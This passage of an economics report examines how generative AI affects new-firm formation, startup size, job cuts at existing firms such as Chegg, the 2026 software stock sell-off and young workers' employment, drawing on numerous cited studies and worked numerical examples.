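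Research with a different measure of exposure reaches a similar conclusion. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, uses language models to score how much AI can help with the early tasks of starting a firm in each industry, based on business handbooks and case studies. It checks the scores against a survey of 582 new entrepreneurs. After ChatGPT's release, firm formation rose by over 10 percent in the industries where AI could help more.

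The increase was concentrated in industries where founders need to experiment, which suggests that AI makes it cheaper to test an idea. A founder might build a trial version of an app in a weekend and drop it if nobody signs up. The dissertation finds no evidence that AI led to more new firms by filling gaps in founders' skills or redirecting capital. The new firms were more likely to survive and grew faster, so the extra entrants do not seem to be mainly weak businesses.

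Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied more than 12 million firms that registered in China from 2021 to 2024. They divided the country into cells of about five square kilometres and, within each city, compared cells that had an AI patent from the 2010s with cells that had none. After ChatGPT's release, cells with a patent gained about five more new firms per quarter than the others. This comes to 51,000 extra firms a quarter nationwide, or 6 percent of all new registrations.

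All of the increase came from firms with less than 1 million yuan of registered capital, while registrations of larger firms fell. The national total of 51,000 extra firms is too high if some founders would have registered elsewhere in the same city anyway and only chose an address near AI companies.

### More firms, smaller firms, more jobs?

Bena and colleagues also report that exposed startups became nearly 25 percent smaller and that employment at new firms in exposed industries rose by about 7 percent. These results seem to contradict each other. Total jobs equal the number of firms times their average size, so 20 percent more firms that are each 25 percent smaller should have 10 percent fewer jobs:

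1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9

But the three figures come from three datasets that cover different firms.

| Estimated effect in exposed industries | Source of the data | Firms covered | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 20% more new firms | Data Axle | New firms with one location | +4% to +47% |
| Nearly 25% fewer employees per startup | Crunchbase and LinkedIn | 42,537 startups, mostly in technology | −35% to −13% |
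| 7.4% more jobs | Census payroll data | Employers less than two years old | −1% to +17% |

Crunchbase is a database that venture capital investors use to find companies. It is likely to include a software startup that hopes to raise millions of dollars, but probably not a new bookkeeping firm. The 25 percent fall therefore applies to startups seeking venture capital and cannot be multiplied by the growth in all new firms.

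A made-up industry shows how the figures can fit together. In a typical year before AI, it gains 10 technology startups with eight workers each and 90 other new firms with four each, for a total of 440 jobs. After AI arrives, the technology startups have six workers each, the 90 other firms are unchanged, and 20 extra firms open with two workers each. The number of new firms has risen 20 percent, and their total jobs have risen to 460, even though the technology startups are 25 percent smaller. The average size of all new firms has fallen by only 13 percent.

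In the real data, if the number of new firms rose by 20 percent and the number of jobs at them by 7.4 percent, their average size must have fallen by about 10 percent. That is plausible, since the increase in new firms in the Data Axle data came entirely from firms that were small for their industry.

The payroll figure is the best guide to total jobs because it covers ordinary employers as well as technology startups, but it is imprecise enough that its range includes zero. Employment at older firms in exposed industries also rose by an estimated 3.4 percent, though this estimate is not clearly above zero or clearly below the figure for new firms. Jobs at new firms in exposed industries probably did not fall, and may have risen.

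Average monthly earnings at these new firms rose by about 5 percent, or $222. Bena and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger demand for workers. It could also mean that new firms now hire more software developers and fewer low-paid staff, which would raise the average even if pay for each job stayed the same.

### How AI-native firms are staffed

Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with others from the same industry and period. Their sample consists of companies that went through Y Combinator, a startup programme, and others that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024. The AI-native firms had 25 percent fewer employees. Engineers made up a 13 percent larger share of their staff, while entry-level workers and managers each made up a share about 15 percent smaller.

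AI-native firms are smaller and have a smaller share of entry-level workers, so the gap in entry-level jobs is larger than the gap in size. If an ordinary startup has 40 employees, including eight entry-level workers and 16 engineers, the AI-native firm has 30, including about five entry-level workers and 13 or 14 engineers. It has 36 percent fewer entry-level jobs. It also has fewer engineers, even though they are a larger share of its staff. Since investors valued the two kinds of firm about equally, the AI-native firm is worth about a third more per employee.

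Kim and Koning attribute the small teams mainly to what the firms sell. An ordinary consulting startup needs more consultants as it gains clients, even if chatbots help each consultant work faster. A startup that sells an AI system to do the analysis can serve more clients with about the same number of staff. Bena and colleagues found that only 1.3 percent of AI-native startups worked on core models or infrastructure, while almost all the others sold products that ran on models from outside suppliers.

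Bena and colleagues estimate that startups exposed to AI have about one employee fewer at the end of their first year than they otherwise would. Nearly four-fifths of that reduction is in occupations whose tasks people seldom give to Claude, while employment in the most exposed occupations hardly changed. Software developers' share of startup jobs rose from 6.6 to 11.3 percent, and the shares of chief executives, marketing managers and operations managers fell most. One explanation is that a company with three people has little need for someone to coordinate them. If so, AI removes some jobs by keeping the firm small, without doing the tasks those jobs involve.

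### Job cuts at existing startups

Startups founded before ChatGPT had to adapt to it, like any other incumbent. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with an average of 11 employees. They measured each firm's exposure as the share of its work, just before ChatGPT's release, that generative AI could do. They estimate that after the release, employment fell by 3.1 percent at a firm with median exposure and 7.5 percent at a fully exposed firm, relative to an unexposed firm.

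The decline came from more people leaving, while hiring hardly changed. Many of those who left were out of work for six months or more, and they tended to move to lower-paid jobs. Employment fell most where AI could do an occupation's core tasks, and appeared to rise where AI helped only with secondary tasks. At full exposure, firms whose founders had computer science degrees cut employment by an estimated 19 percent, compared with 5 percent at other firms. More exposed firms also became more likely to rank among the top fifth by sales. These results look like AI taking over tasks inside firms that kept operating.

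Kharazian and colleagues found the opposite among firms of a similar size that spent heavily on AI, though those firms were already growing quickly. Gupta and colleagues measured exposure to AI by the mix of occupations before ChatGPT, which later growth could not affect, but many of the firms they call exposed may have used little AI.

Hiring by new startups roughly made up for the cuts at existing ones. In the more exposed half of 8,665 markets, each a single industry in one state, the number of new startups rose by 6 percent and their total employment by about 5 percent. Employment at new and existing startups together changed by −0.6 percent, with a range from −2 to +0.9 percent. The share of senior staff rose by half a percentage point.

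The puzzle about firm size also appears within a single dataset. There were 6 percent more new startups and they were 6 percent smaller, which should have left their total employment unchanged, but it rose. The size estimate covers only markets that had a new startup in a given quarter, and most markets had none. If a market gets its first new startup after ChatGPT's release, the startup's jobs count towards total employment, but there is no earlier startup in that market to compare its size with. The estimates for size and total employment are also too imprecise to rule out zero change at the usual 95 percent level.

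### Other explanations for the boom

Business applications surged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and many industries exposed to AI also allow remote work. Across Gallacher's 19 sectors, AI exposure and the scope for remote work have a correlation of 0.91. Across 82 narrower industries, remote work predicts growth in applications better than AI exposure does, and AI exposure adds no clear predictive power once remote work is taken into account. Gallacher argues that the two cannot really be separated, because computer work is easy to do both at home and with AI.

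The timing fits AI better than remote work, since remote work took off in 2020 and the gap between sectors widened steadily only from 2024. Bena and colleagues also got slightly stronger results when they left out 2020, and the same results when they accounted for how many firms each industry lost in the pandemic. Evidence from China also supports the AI explanation. Cai and colleagues compared areas within cities, whereas the end of China's strict Covid controls, a month after ChatGPT's release, affected whole cities at once. Areas with other kinds of patents did not see a similar surge.

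Bena and colleagues found little sign that founders started firms because AI cost them their jobs, which would make the new firms partly a symptom of job losses elsewhere. After 2022, founders in exposed industries were more likely than before to come from fast-growing employers and no more likely to come from shrinking ones or to have taken a pay cut. Gupta and colleagues likewise found that people who left exposed startups were no more likely to become founders.

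But startup databases like Crunchbase would rarely include people who start working for themselves because they lost a job, such as a copywriter who goes freelance. In an early version of *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, Marchesi and Tang found that workers in occupations compatible with AI became more likely to move into self-employment after ChatGPT's release. That could reflect new opportunities, lost jobs or both.

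Tighter venture funding is a more serious problem for the evidence on firm size. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, and startups with less money hire fewer people. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* describes an analysis by the financial firm Citadel, which found that the median startup at the earliest funding stage went from five employees to four in the first quarter of 2023. That was one quarter after ChatGPT's release, probably too soon for AI to be the main cause. Gupta and colleagues still found job cuts when they excluded every firm that had venture funding before ChatGPT, so tighter funding does not explain their result.

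It is also uncertain how far the findings on size apply to other new firms. Most of the detailed evidence on staffing comes from the kind of startup that clusters in California, Massachusetts and New York, the three main centres of venture capital, but most of the new firms are opening elsewhere. In Data Axle, exposed industries saw no extra growth in entry in those three states, and the growth came from the rest of the country.

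### How many jobs are involved

The numbers are still small compared with total employment. The startups that Gupta and colleagues studied had about a million workers, less than 1 percent of the private sector's 134 million jobs. A 3.1 percent cut at all of them would remove about 32,000 jobs.

The gain from new firms is harder to estimate. In the 1980s and 1990s, new firms added an average of 2.8 million jobs in their first year. Under the generous assumptions that they still add that many and that AI raises the number by 7.4 percent in every industry, not only the exposed ones, the gain is about 207,000 jobs, or 0.15 percent of private employment. The executives whom Baslandze and colleagues surveyed expected AI to remove more than twice as many jobs in 2026 alone.

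Founders' accounts also suggest a modest effect. Gusto's *A gender gap is emerging at the frontier of AI-enabled entrepreneurship* (2026) estimates from a survey that about 174,000 (roughly 3.5 percent) of the more than 5 million businesses started in 2025 very likely would not exist without AI. The estimate includes businesses with no employees. Gusto sells payroll software to small firms, and founders can only guess what they would have done without AI.

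New firms may matter more for employment as they age. Firms that entered during the computing era took two decades to reach 42 percent of American employment, and those founded since ChatGPT's release are at most four years old. But sales may be a poor guide to how many people these newer firms will eventually employ, since the startups that Gupta and colleagues followed tended to sell more while employing fewer people.

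## Is AI putting firms out of business, and what happens to their workers?

Turnover also includes the jobs that disappear when older firms lose their customers and close. So far, the damage is easier to find at individual companies than in national statistics, and the best-documented case is a company that has shrunk drastically but not closed.

### Two reasons to cut staff

A company may cut jobs because it uses AI or because its customers do. Suppose a translation agency has ten translators, two salespeople and sales of $1 million a year. If the agency uses AI to draft its translations, it might need only six translators for the same work. Sales per worker would rise from about $83,000 to $125,000. If its clients start translating documents with a chatbot instead, the agency's sales might fall to $500,000. If it then kept five translators and one salesperson, sales per worker would stay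 at about $83,000.

AI has taken over translators' work in both cases. In the second, a salesperson also loses a job, and the agency may never have used AI. No rival agency has to grow, because the clients now produce their own translations. A study that compares AI users with non-users would count the shrinking agency as a non-user.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) lists businesses whose products overlap with what AI now does, including translation and copywriting agencies, the transcription company Rev and the programmers' question site Stack Overflow. Many of them will probably change what they sell, according to the paper, and some may prosper. The list also includes Chegg, an American company that sells homework help by subscription. Its filings cover the whole period since ChatGPT's release.

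### What happened to Chegg

In May 2023 Chegg's chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, told investors that student interest in ChatGPT had jumped in March and was reducing the number of new customers. Chegg's shares fell more than 49 percent in a day, according to Fortune (2023). The next month the company said it would cut about 90 jobs, or 4 percent of its staff, to pursue its own AI strategy.

Much larger job losses followed in 2025, when Chegg cut about 640 jobs in two rounds, according to its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). The company attributes the cuts partly to competition and students' use of generative AI.

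| | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $716m | $377m | −47% |
| Employees at year end | 1,979 | 595 | −70% |
| Employees in the United States | 839 | 184 | −78% |
| Employees per $1m of revenue | 2.8 | 1.6 | −43% |

Most of Chegg's job losses seem to come from lost revenue. The earlier formula for splitting a change in jobs, with revenue as output, gives a more even split, attributing 736 of the 1,384 lost jobs to lower revenue and 648 to fewer workers per dollar of revenue. But Chegg cut staff before its revenue had finished falling. Fortune (2025) reported that the October 2025 round removed 388 jobs, about 45 percent of the workforce, which implies that about 475 people would remain once everyone affected had left. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue was down to $46.5 million, or $186 million a year. If Chegg still had 475 employees then, it had 2.6 for every $1 million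 of revenue, nearly as many as in 2023, and lost revenue accounts for more than nine-tenths of the job losses.

It is harder to say how much of the lost revenue was due to AI. Chegg had already reported a 1 percent fall in revenue for 2022 and described several years of difficulty in higher education on its earnings call for that year. Stocktwits (2023), a website for investors, blamed lower college enrolment, a strong labour market and inflation. In February 2023, before it had noticed any effect from ChatGPT, Chegg forecast a weak first quarter.

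Chegg has a reason to emphasise Google's role in its decline, because it sued Google in February 2025, accusing it of unfairly keeping visitors who would once have clicked through to Chegg's site. Google had broadly rolled out AI-written answers above its search results in August 2024. Students who read those answers may never have decided to replace Chegg with a chatbot, but they no longer saw its subscription offer.

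The best evidence that AI caused most of Chegg's decline is the difference between its two lines of business. In 2025 revenue from academic services, which compete directly with chatbots, fell by 43 percent, while revenue from language courses and job training fell by 7 percent. The gap remained a year later, when EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) reported third-quarter falls of about 50 percent in academic services and 6 percent in training. General problems at the company would probably have hurt both lines. Falling enrolment could hurt academic services more, but hardly enough to halve their revenue in a year.

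Chegg was still operating in November 2026, so it counts in the formula as a surviving firm that lost output, not as an exit. The firms that gained its customers, such as OpenAI and Google, belong to other industries and answer many homework questions for free. Data on the education industry would therefore show a loss of sales and jobs with no matching gain.

### Can closures be seen in the national figures?

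Researchers cannot yet identify exits caused by AI in aggregate data. Statistics on closures record how many jobs were lost and in which industry, but not why, and closures ordinarily eliminate a very large number of jobs. In the first quarter of 2026, workplace closures in the United States eliminated 1.5 million. To raise that figure by a tenth, AI would have to cause the closure of workplaces with 150,000 employees in total in a single quarter, equivalent to about 76 companies the size of Chegg in 2023.

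A smaller effect could still show up within particular industries, such as translation or tutoring. A convincing test would compare the change in closures after late 2022 in industries whose customers can switch to AI with the change in other industries. It would also have to account for higher interest rates, which could force indebted firms to close even if their customers didn't switch.

Bankruptcy counts are a poor measure of closures. A company can go through bankruptcy and keep operating, while a small agency that runs out of clients can pay its bills and close without filing for bankruptcy. Both measures also lag behind a firm's decline. Chegg lost half its annual revenue between 2022 and 2025 without closing or going bankrupt.

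### The software sell-off of 2026

Investors can react to the threat of AI before a firm closes. At the end of January 2026 Anthropic released tools that let its Claude models do legal, sales and marketing work, and software shares fell sharply in the first days of February. Companies with large data analytics businesses, such as Thomson Reuters, were among the hardest hit, according to Semafor's *Software stock slide worsens on AI fears* (2026). An index of large American software and services companies fell for six trading days in a row and lost about $830 billion in value, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). Within another ten days the selling spread to property brokers, legal services and insurers, according to Reuters' *From software to real estate, U.S. sectors under the grip of AI* (2026).

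The software index fell more than 26 percent from late January to its low in April. Investors feared that companies would use AI to write their own programs and stop paying for subscriptions, as students had done with Chegg. The index then recovered, and by early October it was up 5 percent on the year. Analysts had also raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8 to 20.6 percent, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026).

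The recovery was uneven. Herbert (2026) reports in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a *Financial Times* article in Arabic translation, that in late November software shares as a group were slightly down on the year. The security company Palo Alto Networks had risen 89 percent, while Salesforce and Adobe had each fallen more than 30 percent. Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, had fallen 58 percent. Investors had come to think large customer bases and private data would protect some companies, much as Corrado argued about incumbents in general. They no longer expected AI to ruin the whole sector but still expected it to hurt particular firms.

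### A precedent from the 1970s

Bart Hobijn and Boyan Jovanovic gave the best-known account of a new technology lowering the stock market value of old firms. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (2001), they tried to explain why American shares fell so far in 1973 and 1974 and stayed low for so long. The total value of the stock market fell from more than a year's national output in 1972 to about 45 percent of a year's output in 1974, and stayed near that level for roughly a decade.

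Their explanation is that investors could see in the early 1970s that computing would change business, but the firms listed at the time were badly placed to use it. Many of the firms that would use it well did not exist yet, so nobody could buy their shares. The market therefore fell, and it rose again in the 1980s as new companies listed.

Hobijn and Jovanovic argue against the usual explanation for the fall in share prices, the oil crisis of 1973, because the industries that used the most energy did not lose the most value. Industries that later invested heavily in information technology did worse. This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one episode, and high inflation and a slowdown in productivity also lowered share prices in the same years.

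The software sell-off began similarly, with news of a technology from an unlisted company. But the software index regained its losses within months, largely because the same companies recovered, whereas the 1970s market stayed down for a decade. Today's stock market also includes Microsoft and Alphabet, old firms that are major suppliers of AI. The market as a whole may therefore not fall as it did in 1973, even if AI eventually replaces many firms.

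### Why share prices say little about jobs

A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to make, and profits can change while jobs stay the same or move in the opposite direction. Suppose a software company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $80 million, leaving a profit of $20 million. Competition from AI forces it to cut prices by 5 percent, but it keeps the same customers and needs the same staff. Its profit drops to $15 million, and if investors expect the drop to last, the shares lose about a quarter of their value.

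Now suppose the firm saves $5 million a year by replacing 50 employees with AI. Profit returns to $20 million and the shares recover, but 50 people have lost their jobs. So neither the software sector's fall nor its recovery is good evidence of whether jobs are safe.

Investors can also be right, as they were about Chegg. Its shares collapsed in May 2023, before it had made any large job cuts, and 70 percent of its jobs disappeared over the next two full years. But Chegg is famous because the prediction came true. People are less likely to remember the software companies whose shares fell in February and recovered by October.

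### What a mass layoff costs

How people lose their jobs can matter as much to them as how many jobs disappear. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter measured how job loss affects earnings, using American Social Security records from 1974 onwards. They followed men who had worked for at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and then lost their jobs when it cut its workforce by 30 percent or more. They compared these men's later earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs.

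Over the next 20 years, the displaced men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. These totals give less weight to later losses.

Few people stay unemployed for close to 1.4 years, so most of the loss must come from lower earnings in later jobs. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (2020), Marta Lachowska, Alexandre Mas and Stephen Woodbury studied workers displaced during the Great Recession, using records from Washington State, one of the few places where employers report hours as well as pay. They found that the lasting losses came mainly from lower hourly wages, which recovered slowly.

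In Washington, more than half of displaced workers' wage losses came from the end of a good match between a particular worker and a particular employer. For example, an insurer may pay a claims handler well because she knows its policies, brokers and old computer system, but much of that knowledge is worth little to other employers. Some firms also pay all their staff more than other firms would pay the same people, but losing this premium explained only 17 percent of the losses. About 70 percent of displaced workers moved to employers whose premiums were at least as high, and they still earned less.

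Employers' pay premiums matter more in Europe. In *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, Antoine Bertheau and colleagues (2023) used the same method to compare seven countries. Lost premiums explained at least 40 percent of the fall in displaced workers' wages in every country. Total earnings losses were smallest in Denmark and Sweden and about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, mainly because workers there were less likely to find another job.

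None of these estimates is specific to AI. A translator whose agency loses its clients to chatbots may do worse than the average displaced worker, because other agencies are losing clients for the same reason. The finding that losses double in a weak labour market supports this. A receptionist from the same agency, however, has skills that employers in many industries can use.

Mass layoffs also happen at firms that survive. Chegg cut far more than 30 percent of its staff, so its former employees would count as displaced in the American research even though Chegg is still open. Task substitution can also cause sudden cuts, as it did for the telephone operators. Firm turnover is worse for workers mainly because a closing firm cannot spread out the job losses or move people into other jobs.

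### When a competitor innovates

In *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (2020), Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou and colleagues came closer to comparing the two routes directly. They matched American workers' earnings records with patents held by their employers and by competing firms. They valued each patent by how much its owner's share price rose when the patent was granted.

After a worker's own firm innovated, earnings grew slightly faster on average but varied more from worker to worker. Some employees shared in the profits, while others presumably had skills that the new method made unnecessary. After competitors innovated, average earnings grew more slowly and large drops in earnings became more common.

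Because of that second pattern, a reader who looks only at the average can miss most of the harm. Suppose 100 people work for a firm losing business to a rival, and their average earnings fall by 2 percent. Each might lose 2 percent, or five might lose 40 percent while the other 95 lose nothing. The results look more like the second case.

Innovation by a competitor therefore seems to be worse for workers than innovation by their own employer. This fits the evidence on robots, where firms that automated usually grew and their rivals shrank. But the findings are correlations, and patents are an imperfect measure of AI use, because a firm can replace much of its clerical work with subscription software without patenting anything.

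### Layoffs and slower hiring

An existing firm that automates gradually may not need to lay anyone off. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clerks and 15 percent of them leave each year to retire or take other jobs. If it stops replacing them, it will have 850 clerks after one year and 614 after three, a reduction of 386 without any layoffs. If the insurer closed instead, all 1,000 clerks would lose their jobs at once, along with everyone else who worked there. Those who had been there longest would probably lose the most, since they would have the most knowledge that was useful only at that insurer.

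Slower hiring also harms the people the insurer would otherwise have hired. They are typically younger, and slower hiring of this kind may partly explain the gap in hiring between young workers in exposed occupations and their peers. Studies of displaced workers leave them out because they have no previous wage to compare with.

*The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), by Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz, gives the closest measure of what young people might lose if AI shuts them out of clerical work. Canadian men who left college in a typical recession started on earnings about 9 percent lower than they would have had otherwise. The gap halved within five years and disappeared within ten, partly because the men moved to better employers as the economy recovered. The young people affected by AI could recover in the same way if other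 occupations are hiring, as did young women who might once have become telephone operators. If AI permanently reduces entry-level hiring in many occupations at once, there may not be as many better jobs to move to.

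## What do the data since 2022 show?

The two routes should leave different traces in employment data.

| | Automation inside firms | Firm turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs at firms that stay open | Fall compared with other jobs at the same firm | Need not change |
| Other jobs at affected firms | Stay, or grow with sales | Disappear too |
| How workers lose out | Often through slower hiring | Through layoffs when workplaces close |
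| Jobs at new workplaces | Need not change | Rise in exposed industries |

A firm that loses customers but survives falls between the two columns, since it may stop hiring in every occupation at once.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed figures come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month in ADP's records up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. It rose about 4 percent even in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of widespread job loss.

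Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

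Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but the rate at which young workers left their jobs also fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed group as in the least exposed. This is what would happen if many employers acted like the insurer that stops replacing clerks who leave. There may be exceptions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on California unemployment claims that suggests more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

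The kind of AI use also seems to matter. In its data, Anthropic distinguishes conversations in which people delegate a task to its Claude models from those in which they use Claude to learn, check their work or improve a draft. One standard deviation more delegation was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth for the youngest workers, and the difference shrank steadily with age. The second kind of use was not linked to job losses in this way.

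These results fit task substitution, but slower hiring alone does not prove it, because a firm that is losing customers also tends to stop hiring before it lays anyone off.

### How much of the gap arises inside firms

Comparing young workers in different occupations at the same firm can help separate the two explanations. Suppose a consultancy employs 80 young people in jobs exposed to AI and 20 in other jobs, while a supermarket chain employs 20 in exposed jobs and 80 in others. The consultancy loses clients and cuts every kind of job by a fifth, while the supermarket chain expands every kind by a tenth. Across both firms, the number of young people in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 86, and the number in other jobs rises from 100 to 104. The gap in growth is 18 percentage points, but comparing occupations within each firm would show no gap, because neither firm changed its mix of jobs.

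In the ADP data, part of the gap remains when occupations are compared within firms. Across all firms, young workers' employment growth was 19.3 percentage points lower in the most exposed group of occupations than in the least exposed, and 16.4 points lower in the second most exposed group. Within firms, the gaps were about 7 and 11 percent. Roughly a third of the gap therefore remains for the most exposed group and two-thirds for the second, but these fractions are approximate because the two comparisons use different samples of firms.

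The estimate for the most exposed group is also fragile. If the sample includes only firms with at least ten young workers throughout and enough of them in each exposure group, the gap falls to about 5 percent and could be zero. In the August 2025 version of the study, the gap was 11 percent under the same rules, before the researchers improved how they matched jobs to exposure scores. The estimate for the second group has been more stable, at 10 to 12 percent.

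The rest of the gap comes from differences between firms. Employers with many young people in exposed jobs cut back on young workers in general, or expanded more slowly than other employers. They may have lost business to competitors, as the consultancy did. Or higher interest rates may have hit them harder, or AI may have let them manage with fewer junior staff of every kind. The data do not show which firms gained or lost customers, so we cannot tell how much of this part of the gap comes from business stealing.

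None of the main result comes from firm turnover, because the sample includes only firms with payroll records in every month from January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap when they let firms enter and leave the sample. This only partly tests the effect of turnover, because an established company can enter ADP's records by becoming a client and leave them by switching to another payroll provider. Few firms in the sample have fewer than ten employees, so most new businesses are missing, and the researchers acknowledge that some entry-level jobs may have moved to such businesses. AI-native startups are unlikely to have filled much of the gap, however, since they hire relatively few entry-level workers.

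### Is AI the cause?

Employment in exposed occupations was already following a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed group rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed group early in the pandemic. Relative employment had returned to its earlier level by November 2022, then fell by a further 17 or 18 points. The end of the pandemic boom would explain the return to the earlier level but not the later fall.

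Differences in education are harder to rule out as an explanation. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates leaves the 18-point gap unchanged, and controlling for remote work reduces it only to 15 points, but controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces it to 9. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case disrupted schooling, rather than AI, would explain that reduction. Or education may be part of how AI affects work, since language models are good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. With all three controls together, the gap is 8 points and no longer clearly different from zero.

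The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed by 13 points in ADP's data, but by only 2 points in the survey, which is within the margin of error. Both sources show gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. The evidence is therefore strongest for office work, and it would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to the whole economy.

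Government records on employers and their workers show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker 2026) compares combinations of industry and state with more and less AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The main reason was that employers hired fewer people, including fewer replacements for workers who had left. Greater exposure is linked to lower youth employment in most sectors, not just technology.

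The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young employees. An industry with 100 employees that hires 20 people a year has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If it shrinks to 88 employees and hires 17 or 18 people a year, the rate is still about 20 percent, even though it hires two or three fewer people each year.

Tucker estimates that changes in interest rate policy could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in youth employment. Hiring also dropped almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have automated much entry-level work. According to Census Bureau figures that Esposito and Zhang cite, only 3.7 percent of employers were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023. Some firms may have held back on hiring because they expected to automate the work later, but other causes probably contributed to the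 early drop.

### Changes inside existing jobs

If AI mainly reorganised work within firms, many people would keep their jobs but do different tasks. Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) looked for this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, using the monthly survey that measures US unemployment. They gave each worker an exposure score based on occupation, and an adoption score based on how often employers in the worker's industry ask for AI skills in job advertisements.

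Since language models arrived, people in highly exposed jobs have become more likely to change activities within the same job, compared with other workers. Unemployed people from jobs with high exposure and adoption have become less likely to find work, and employed people in such jobs have become less likely to switch employers. Their risk of losing a job has changed little compared with that of other groups. They still have lower unemployment than workers in less exposed jobs, but the gap has narrowed.

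Ahn and Carollo conclude that AI has shifted work mainly through the reorganisation of tasks within firms and weaker demand for the most exposed workers. The fall in job switching supports their conclusion. If AI-native firms were growing quickly at the expense of older ones, exposed workers should be changing employers more often. But the survey covers workers, not firms, so it cannot show whether the employers that stopped hiring had automated work or lost customers.

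AI's effect on unemployment is small so far. Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have raised the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that remains once booms and recessions have passed, by about 0.2 percentage points, or one in every 500 people in the labour force. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain.

Danish records show even less change. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared workers who said they used AI chatbots with non-users in the same occupation at similar firms. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after adoption, and Esposito and Zhang report that the estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent.

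That is strong evidence that using a chatbot did not quickly change a Danish worker's pay or hours, but weaker evidence about either route. If chatbots reduce the demand for translators, those who use them and those who don't may both lose work, and the comparison will show no difference. The comparison also leaves out people whom employers never hired. Makridis and Johnston add in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that collective agreements cover about 82 percent of Danish workers and only 12 percent of Americans. Pay may therefore respond more slowly in Denmark than in the United States.

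### New and existing workplaces

The most direct attempt to compare the two routes uses job flows at American workplaces. Esposito and Zhang added up the jobs created when workplaces opened and the net change in jobs at existing workplaces, in 72 industries from the end of 2022 to March 2026. They checked whether either figure differed in industries whose workers do more tasks that a language model could speed up, adjusting for industry size and differences between broad sectors.

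| Jobs as a percentage of 2019 employment | Average industry | Difference with one standard deviation more AI exposure | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained at openings | +16.2 | +0.2 | −3.5 to +4.0 |
| Net change at existing workplaces, including closures | −13.6 | −1.1 | −4.7 to +2.5 |
| Total | +2.6 | −0.9 | −2.8 to +1.1 |

Both automation inside firms and firm turnover would increase job losses at existing workplaces in exposed industries, and turnover would also increase job gains at new ones. The data show neither pattern. Existing workplaces lost 13.6 percent of their jobs, but they were losing jobs at least as fast between 2019 and 2022, and new workplaces more than made up for the losses.

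However, the ranges are wide enough to include large effects. An industry with 1 million workers and one standard deviation more exposure could have lost an extra 47,000 jobs at existing workplaces, or gained an extra 40,000 at new ones, without contradicting the results.

The youth gap in ADP's data would be hard to detect at this scale. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs in that sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Employment in those groups grew 21 points less than in the others. Multiplying the three figures gives the shortfall as a share of all jobs:

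0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012

Even if the gap were real and applied to the whole country, it would be at most about 1.2 percent of jobs. A large change for recent graduates can occur with almost no visible change in an industry's total employment.

The categories don't match the two routes exactly, either. Losses at existing workplaces include closures, so a firm that automates and a firm that shuts both add to the same figure. Openings include new branches of existing companies. Data that separated closures from staff cuts, and new firms from new branches, would test the turnover route better.

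Exposure here also measures the work that an industry's employees do, not how much AI helps someone start a firm. Esposito and Zhang therefore made a second comparison, using scores of how much AI can help founders from *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship*. Job gains at openings were about 5 percentage points higher in the industries with the highest scores than in those with the lowest. With only 27 industries, the standard error is as large as the estimate.

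### Why a slow change could leave no trace

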